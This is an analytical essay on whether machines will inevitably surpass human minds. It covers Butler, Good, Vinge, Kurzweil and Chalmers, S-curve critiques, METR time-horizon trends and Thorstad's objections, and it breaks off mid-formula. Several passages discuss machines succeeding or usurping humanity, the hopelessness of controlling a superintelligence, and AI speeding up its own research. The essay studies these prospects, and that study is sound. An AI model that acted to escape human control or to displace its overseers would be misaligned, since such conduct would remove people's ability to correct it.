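# Is it inevitable that machines will surpass human minds? Prediction and value in forecasts of machine intelligence

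## What is forecast, and what "inevitable" can mean

Since the mid-nineteenth century, writers, mathematicians and engineers have forecast that machines will think better than people, and that people will then give way to the machines or merge with them. Some forecasters name a decade, and many call the outcome inevitable. Someone who believes a technology cannot be stopped has little reason to ask whether anyone should build it, and some reason to want to build it first. Whether the belief is right depends on what exactly forecasters expect and what they mean by "inevitable", and they differ on both more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

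### From Butler to Kurzweil

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to levers, watches and steam engines, and concluded that people were building their own successors. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described these successors as our offspring, who would carry on human culture without human bodies.

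The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added the claim that even frightened governments, acting together, could not halt the process. He also popularized the name "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, added the claim that people will merge with the machines rather than lose to them. He based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

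In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both claimed that the singularity had arrived. It is hard to say what would confirm or refute them, because the word has several meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that people use it loosely for any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable effects, and strictly for a moment when speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses it only for Good's intelligence explosion.

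### Matching, exceeding, giving way

The usual forecast is that machines will match human minds, exceed them, and then replace or absorb them. Chalmers named three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and this is the level a machine must reach to surpass human minds. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Because AI is defined by comparison with the average human and AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent one, a machine can count as AI and still fall well short of AI+.

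These definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity by which we can rank people, machines and mice. Chalmers knows that many researchers reject this assumption. He notes that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and much less well with wisdom. If a machine were far better than humans at one and worse at the other, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had surpassed human minds.

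Machines could reach human-level intelligence without surpassing it. This could happen if engineers first reached that level by emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Past a certain point, making the simulation more faithful would not make it more intelligent. Chalmers calls such a method non-extendible and compares it with biological reproduction, which doesn't produce more intelligent children when people do it better. He doubts that progress would stop there for long, because faster or modified emulations would help people find an extendible method, but that further claim needs its own support.

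Machines could also exceed us without displacing us. Good called his machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If it were, humans would own a machine far cleverer than themselves and remain in charge. Vinge thought this hopeless, and wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. They disagree about control, and people can do that even if they agree on how intelligent the machines will be.

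Forecasts also differ on whether machines will replace humans or absorb them. Butler expected people to live on as the horse and the dog live with us, treated kindly but no longer masters. This is succession, the passing of control over the future from humans to machines, without absorption. Kurzweil expects a civilisation with no distinction between human and machine. Moravec wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though he also imagined copying human minds into machines. Butler's letter also suggests that succession may not require superior minds. His machines gain ground because more people every day spend their lives tending them, and in place of intellect they have a "self-regulating, self-acting power".

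Separating the steps matters because someone can think each one is at least as likely as not, given the one before it, and still think the full sequence probably won't happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that they give matching a probability of 0.9, exceeding 0.8 if matching happens, and replacement or absorption 0.5 if exceeding happens. The probability of the full sequence is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

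### Five ways to talk about the future

Sentences about the future can sound alike but commit the speaker to different things. Here is one sentence about machine intelligence in five forms, with an arbitrary year.

| Form | The sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional prediction | "Machines will surpass human minds by 2060." | The end of 2060 without such machines |
| Conditional forecast | "If neither war nor prohibition interrupts research, machines will surpass human minds by 2060." | Uninterrupted research up to 2060 that fails to produce them |
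| Extrapolated trend | "At the pace of the past twenty years, machines will pass the best human scores in 2060." | A bend in the curve, or evidence that the scores measure the wrong thing |
| Scenario | "Suppose that machines surpass human minds in 2060. Here is how courts and armies might respond." | A contradiction or an absurdity in the story; its failure to happen is no objection |
| Prophecy | "It is the destiny of machines to surpass human minds." | Nothing that anyone could observe |

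Chalmers makes a conditional forecast that there will be AI++ within centuries "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. Quoting the forecast without this condition misrepresents it. In the same paper, Chalmers makes a far more modest unconditional estimate, with a credence somewhere over one-half that human-level AI will exist before 2100.

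In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general performance, then extrapolated past hardware trends to forecast when computers would reach that level. Extending this forecast from hardware to intelligence requires the further assumption that software will keep up, and Chalmers considers software the larger obstacle.

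Vinge was confident that the singularity would come, but he also described what might happen if it never did. In that scenario, hardware stops improving early in the 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, nothing ever "wakes up", and people look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress.

This literature contains some prophecy, though less than its critics suppose. Kurzweil describes intelligence spreading outward to saturate matter and energy, and calls this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". Staff at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worked on the same prospect, wrote instead that they did not see it as their job to foretell whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because if the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene.

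### Four strengths of "inevitable"

The weakest claim people make when they call machine superiority "inevitable" is that it is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature permit machines that surpass us. There is a good case for this. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think that engineers, who have some foresight, can produce it too. But physical possibility implies very little about what will happen, since the laws of nature also permit a city on the floor of the Atlantic.

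Eventual inevitability is the claim that something will happen at some unspecified time. Butler made this claim in 1863, when he called machine supremacy "simply a question of time". Dated inevitability is the claim that something is certain to happen within a stated number of years. Kurzweil comes close to it when he says that his 1989 book showed a future "headed inevitably" toward machines far more intelligent than people, and puts their arrival before 2050. Good more cautiously claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by the end of the twentieth century.

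The claim that AI+ will arrive some day can be much more probable than the claim that it will arrive by a given date. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of the first AI+. The probability that it has arrived after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after a decade, 63 per cent after a century and more than 99 per cent after five centuries. A person can therefore consistently be almost sure that AI+ will arrive some day and think it unlikely to arrive this decade. But even unlimited time does not guarantee its arrival. If each year also brings a 0.25 per cent chance of a catastrophe that makes AI+ permanently impossible, the probability that AI+ ever arrives is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent.

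An event is practically inevitable if no person, firm or state, acting alone or together, can prevent it. This is what Vinge meant when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. Practical inevitability differs from certainty. One can be nearly certain that the shops will be full on the last Saturday before Christmas, although every shopper is free to stay at home. Similarly, a forecaster may be confident that nobody *will* stop the development of superintelligence without having shown whether anybody *could*. Vinge traced the singularity to "the humans' natural competitiveness", but whether such competition makes the singularity impossible to stop is a separate question. He also thought that people who cannot prevent it can still shape it, much as a small push sets the path of an avalanche.

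Although he was at least half joking (the same letter contains a courtship between steam engines), Butler saw that "it will come in the end" leaves open whether anyone can do something about it now. Later writers often don't separate the two ideas. Butler declared that no philosophic mind could doubt the coming supremacy of the machines, but he then called for the immediate destruction of every machine on earth. He added that if people reply that this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun.

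Fernando Borretti's post *On Inevitability* (August 2026) criticizes the slide from eventual to practical inevitability. Borretti imagines someone who argues that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, and that we should therefore build superintelligent AI today. He answers that one might as well say, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" The premise may well be true, but it concerns eventual inevitability, and the advice to build now would need at least the practical kind. The sea will eventually take a town on an eroding coast, but the council still has good reason to mend the wall this winter, because the people who live there care about the years in between.

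This objection does not apply to claims that give a date, as Borretti recognises. He suggests writing "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, so that a speaker has to say whether superintelligence is 10-inevitable or million-inevitable. He also denies that superintelligence is inevitable in the short term, but for a separate reason, which is that people still control whether anyone builds it.

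### Good for whom, needed for what

None of this settles whether anyone should welcome the outcome, though forecasters usually discuss that too. A future may be good for people now alive, or good for the machines that inherit it. Some would also call a future good regardless of whom it is good for, because a universe with more joy in it is better whoever has the joy. Butler called the coming machines "glorious creatures", free of avarice and shame, and supposed that people would probably be better off under their rule than they are now. Yet he asked every well-wisher of the human species to make war on them. By his own account, the war would preserve humanity's standing but would not make anyone more comfortable, so his argument gives no reason to fight to a reader who values comfort above standing. Borretti asks who would benefit from the vast wealth that others say superintelligence would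 create. He expects the economy to grow explosively and the benefits to go to someone other than us.

To say that we need something is to say that we can't achieve some end without it, so the claim can't be assessed until the speaker names the end. Good named survival in the opening sentence of his paper, which says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His claim fails if anything else would secure survival, or if the machine would endanger it. Need is also different from desirability. A patient may need an amputation that is not desirable for its own sake, and a holiday can be desirable though nobody needs it. Neither kind of claim is evidence that the thing will happen, unless one adds that people can get what they want or need and will act to get it. For example, people needed a treatment for smallpox for many centuries before they had even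 a vaccine.

### The five positions

Writers on this question take roughly five positions. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a long trend in technology is carrying machines past human minds, and that we can use the trend to predict when. Chalmers holds that machines will surpass us within centuries unless a disaster prevents it or people choose not to build them. Vinge holds that rivalry makes such a refusal futile, since anyone who abstains only lets someone else get there first. Borretti holds that building such machines is a choice, and he points to valuable technologies that societies have given up. Others hold that nobody can predict the outcome, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

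## The argument from the long trend of technology

Kurzweil and Moravec think they can predict that a machine will have a better mind than ours without knowing which invention will make it possible. They reason that computing has improved steadily through a long run of inventions that hardly anyone foresaw. An insurer similarly forecasts how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

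### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second a thousand inflation-adjusted dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling would appear as a straight line, so the doubling was getting faster. He estimated that the speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

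Kurzweil argues that people use the best tools they have to make the next ones, so each improvement speeds up the one after it. Better and cheaper tools also attract more money, which speeds up progress further. In his account, any single method of making the tools, which he calls a paradigm, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as its potential runs out, so a graph of its progress is S-shaped. Engineers then turn to another method, which continues from the level the old one reached. Together, the successive S-curves produce exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period.

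Computing is Kurzweil's main example. Mechanical calculators processed the 1890 US census, machines built from relays helped to break German codes in the Second World War, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these five methods. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to fail by 2019 but computing to keep getting cheaper.

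He also made a much larger claim, that the rate of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice that pace, the next at four times, and so on, since ten decades then contain 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress. The sum is correct, but it needs a unit of technical progress, and nobody has one comparable to the prices and speeds we use to measure computing.

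The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked the points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil answered that the trend became clearer as he added more machines, and that no calculator from 1901 could compete on price and performance with a device from 2001. This is a good answer for computing. Still, the process he describes depends on human decisions at every stage, because people have to want better computers and pay for the research. Kurzweil assumes that success will keep bringing in the money. That is reasonable while better computers make their owners richer, but the price record can't guarantee that people will keep paying.

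### From cells to machines

Kurzweil thinks that the same law governed life before technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. During the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, major changes took only tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands. Each stage built on the one before. DNA recorded the results of evolution's experiments, and a species with a reasoning brain and an opposable thumb could then run its own. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he later extended the curve back to the Big Bang, as a steady growth of order, and forward to the merger with machines, which he expects in the mid-2040s. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review in The New Republic, reports that his 2024 book keeps the date of 2045, and credits him with many accurate long-range claims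 about computing power.

Moravec used evolution differently in *Mind Children*. People inherit both genes and culture, he argued, and culture now changes far faster than genes do. Every year machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending culture. Once they can look after themselves and build their own successors, human evolution can continue through them alone. Moravec compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals, and that the carbon molecules that grew up around them later took over. The comparison shows how a takeover could happen without anyone planning it, but gives no reason to think one is inevitable.

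The idea of a law of acceleration is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived one from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams then applied it to thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a physical force, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He deserves little credit for foreseeing the present boom in AI, because progress was still finite in 2025 and coal output is a poor measure of how well people think.

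Kurzweil has better data than Adams for the twentieth century, but not for the four billion years before it. One of his central graphs uses a list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, compiled by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that one of the 15 timelines he combined had reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was no less important than the internet, and he wondered whether the crowding of milestones toward the present might be an illusion caused by people remembering recent events better than remote ones.

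Even if its dates were perfect, the list would follow only the branch of life that led to people with computers. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, objects to picturing evolution as a ladder. Every species alive today has behind it some three billion years of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are, yet they have developed no technology. If evolution as such produced accelerating intelligence, we should expect to see it on more than one branch.

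### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis's main objection is that nothing grows exponentially for long. When rabbits breed in a fenced field, their numbers rise quickly while there is plenty of grass and then level off as it runs short. In the simplest model of such growth, the logistic, the rate of growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that remains. The size at time *t* is

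X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment when growth is half complete, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to an exponential. Modis found that an exponential fits total American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. After 1951 it fits worse and worse.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that he had made the same point about S-curves in his own book. He repeated that a particular method levels off, but the basic measures of information technology keep improving as one method replaces another. For computing, the basic measure is calculations per second per dollar. He dismissed most of Modis's other examples of levelling off, such as car accidents and economic output, because they are not information technologies. He accepted that the physics of matter and energy limits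 computing, but he put that limit trillions of times above the level at the time.

Modis argued that successive methods, each with its own S-curve, together form a larger S-curve that also levels off. His example was the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then slowed as few stable elements remained to be found. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but their dispute is about this larger curve. Both accept that each method has a limit and that computing as a whole has one too. They disagree about whether the larger limit will stop progress before machines surpass us. Vinge, in a comment printed with the same chapter, asked the more useful question of how much computing and what software would be enough, since a limit above that level would not keep machines from surpassing us.

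Modis tried to estimate how far away ceilings usually are. An exponential exceeds the matching S-curve by 15 per cent once the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he thinks most people would notice a gap of that size. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth. So a technology that is already changing people's lives should have roughly a tenfold increase left. Computing breaks this rule. Banks and armies already relied on computers when Kurzweil was a student in the 1960s, and by his figures, computing for a given price improved several billionfold between then and 2012.

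Early on, the shape of the curve can't settle the dispute either. If a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles in every period, and has a ceiling of M, its size after *n* periods is M / (1 + (M − 1)/2ⁿ).

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

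After five periods, even the low ceiling makes a difference of only 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten, the low ceiling is obvious, but the high one still can't be detected. A forecaster who has watched ten clean doublings can therefore rule out a ceiling near the present level, but can't tell whether the next ten will happen.

Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to predict a limit, even for a quantity that obviously has one. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its limit, at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would rise from 18 to 33 per cent over ten years. Today about nine Americans in ten use the internet. Modis did expect a new S-curve to begin after about a decade of slow growth, but a limit that may rise after ten years doesn't undermine the case made by Kurzweil, who says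 much the same about computing. Kurzweil replied that the number of users was never a basic measure and that the number of people doing anything is bound to level off.

Predicting exponential change from the milestones has worked no better. When Modis extended his list assuming exponential change, he got an event as important as the internet in 2009, another in 2015, and one every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. An S-curve put the next such event in 2033.

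### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, machines will surpass human minds only if their intelligence grows too. Kelly could find no evidence that it was growing exponentially by any measure. He wrote that the resources people put into AI were growing exponentially instead. He asked Kurzweil about this, and Kurzweil replied that intelligence comes in levels and that each level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms than the last. Exponential growth in resources therefore adds levels at a steady pace. Kurzweil thought that few levels remained before machines matched the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our reasoning, and he kept his prediction of human-level AI by 2029.

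Kurzweil's theory is more modest than his readers might expect. If each level requires many times more computing power than the one before, we can't use the curve for computing to predict when machines will overtake us unless we also know how many levels are left. Kurzweil bases his estimate of that number on his view of how the brain works, and the long record of falling prices is not evidence for it.

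He is more convincing when he denies that he cares only about hardware. In his reply to Modis he cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had studied a standard production-planning problem. A computer would have needed 82 years to solve it in 1988 but only about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. So software can improve even faster than hardware. But people already knew how to state this problem exactly and could check the answer, which isn't true of much of what we value in a good mind.

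### The time horizon

Those who argue from trends today have a measure that is closer to intelligence than the price of computing is. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI model. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert 12 hours, though the model itself may finish far sooner.

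When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates for 14 models on a revised set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

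Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 14 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, models would get there in about 340 days. If it doubles every 207 days, close to the pace over the whole period since 2019, they would need about 790. Both rates are reasonable readings of the same record, but they give dates more than a year apart, and the gap widens with every further doubling.

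In the spring of 2026, METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, described values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks then in use. A horizon of 167 hours is about ten times that limit. There were too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models, and long tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to pay an expert to spend days or weeks on each one.

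In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167, a working month, takes just over two doublings, so at that pace models would get there in a little over seven months. The exponential trend had held through the range that METR had earlier been unable to measure.

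That is evidence for the trend, but, as the table above shows, it implies little about a ceiling. By Modis's arithmetic, a horizon of 40 hours could already be 13 per cent of a ceiling of about 300 hours, less than two working months, and the S-curve would differ from an exponential by only 15 per cent. METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that even the human times for METR's longest tasks are estimates.

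The choice of tasks also matters. All the original tasks involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called this an important limitation because AI capabilities differ greatly between kinds of work. The November tests included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, coding and mathematics have gained most from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, because a computer can check the answers. Training a model this way to choose a good direction for research is harder, since nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. If surpassing human minds includes this sort of judgement, a curve for checkable tasks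 could rise for a long time without showing that machines were close to surpassing us.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the curve is misleading even about software. He compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and he finds that models can handle only much shorter pieces of them. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon on OpenAI's real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. But his comparison bears directly on the weakest step in the trend argument, the inference from test scores to real work.

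Other evidence from inside a company favours Kurzweil. His law depends on each generation of tools speeding up the next, and METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't check these findings well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

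METR also looked for anything in algorithms, computing power or data that might stop the progress. It saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and had no confidence in this conclusion. Those 12 months are also only a small part of the 19 years until Kurzweil's date of 2045.

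## The argument that machines will surpass us unless something prevents it

Chalmers bases his argument on what people can build, what those machines could build in turn, and what could prevent either, rather than on extrapolating a curve. He argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ (more intelligent than any human) within decades of that, and AI++ (superintelligence) within decades more. Each step is conditional on nothing preventing it ("absent defeaters"), so the conclusion is too. A reader who rejects only the step to AI++ can still expect machines to surpass us.

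### From the brain to AI

The main argument for the first step is that if the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, people should eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation would count as AI, because for this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This sets aside the objection from philosophers such as John Searle that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything or being conscious. Even if they are right, such a machine could do better than us at science or war.

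The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Even if it does, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. A harder objection to answer is that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and nothing artificial could do its work. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the question as settled.

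In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and gave rough dates for brain emulation. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. The first step of the argument is easy to accept over such a long period, but it is of little use to anyone planning for the next twenty years.

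The other support is that unguided evolution has already produced human intelligence. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a difficulty with this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it was easy. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. After reading Shulman and Bostrom, Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously but ranked it below the argument from emulation.

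Engineers built today's AI systems by a third route, machine learning, in which a program improves its performance by training on data. Chalmers listed this method as a possibility in 2010. Whether these systems already count as AI in his sense depends on which of their abilities one compares with an average person's.

### From AI to AI+

The second step assumes that the method that produces AI is extendible, meaning that improving the method yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Emulation would also require some other method.

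Rejecting this step requires believing either that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at our own level. Either would be a remarkable coincidence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the method only has to take machines from the level of an average person to above that of the most intelligent one, and computer scientists have often improved a working program by more than that. This makes the second step the best supported of the three, at least for abilities that engineers know how to train.

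### The proportionality thesis

The third step is a stricter version of Good's intelligence explosion. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it should be able to design a better machine than they can. If each new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows exponentially. The 49th generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

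This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He also describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... never rises above about 1.214, so the machines would never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than their first designers.

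The table compares these two cases with one in between, in which the gains shrink more slowly. The starting level is 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 | none |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of 10%, and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

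In the middle case, intelligence has no ceiling but takes about 620 generations to double, so there is no explosion. Even in the last case, the machines end up more intelligent than the people who built them. Diminishing returns would therefore weaken the forecast of superintelligence much more than the forecast that machines will surpass us.

Chalmers briefly defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person of his day designed nothing of importance. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the collection of commentaries reports that one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander,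 did raise the problem that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design.

Greater speed might make up for some of the shortfall. Suppose designers double the speed of computers every two years, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. An endless series of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series, but speeds could increase enormously first. A machine that did in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project did in years would be far beyond us, even if none of its ideas were better than theirs.

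A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as one who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. The same doubts apply to machines unless they differ from teachers in a relevant way. One difference is that people can copy a program in minutes, whereas every new teacher has to learn from the beginning. But copying a program doesn't improve it, so Good's argument still needs evidence about how designing AI works.

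### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes up the question that had disappointed Chalmers. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He objects that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were available, so his success is poor evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with skill in design, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

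Thorstad's main evidence comes from economists who study research. He compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines won't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who works on it.

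He is probably right about the difficulty, but chips kept improving throughout those 43 years. Companies and governments made up for the fall in productivity by increasing their research effort about 7 per cent a year on average. Whether progress slows therefore depends on whether effort can grow faster than difficulty. In the process Chalmers describes, the machines supply the effort, and each generation would have more and better machines. We can't infer from the eighteenfold fall whether their effort would grow faster than the difficulty.

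Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is a good objection to the four-year series of doublings, because a faster designer still has to wait for someone to mine the materials, build the factory and generate the power. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and the smallest are already only about ten atoms wide.

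Better hardware may also add less intelligence than expected. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in points means exponential growth in those odds.

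Thorstad is most persuasive about the fastest forecasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still, and in Bostrom's example intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad notes that Bostrom got the falling difficulty from Moore's law by supposing that chips had improved with roughly constant effort. But the effort had grown enormously, which suggests that difficulty was rising.

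Chalmers needs much less than this. Thorstad argues that even exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion, since intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth at that pace would contradict Chalmers's estimate of decades between AI+ and AI++, but it would still produce superintelligence within centuries. Thorstad can defeat that conclusion only if growth stops or slows almost to nothing. The tendencies he describes could have that effect, but he hasn't shown that they would.

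### Does AI research now feed on itself?

For most of this debate, nobody could observe AI contributing much to AI research. Now people can, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the contribution must be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. By this they mean that progress would speed up even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. More capable AI makes research more productive, research makes the algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next AI more capable. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power in training to reach the same capability. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if

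*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

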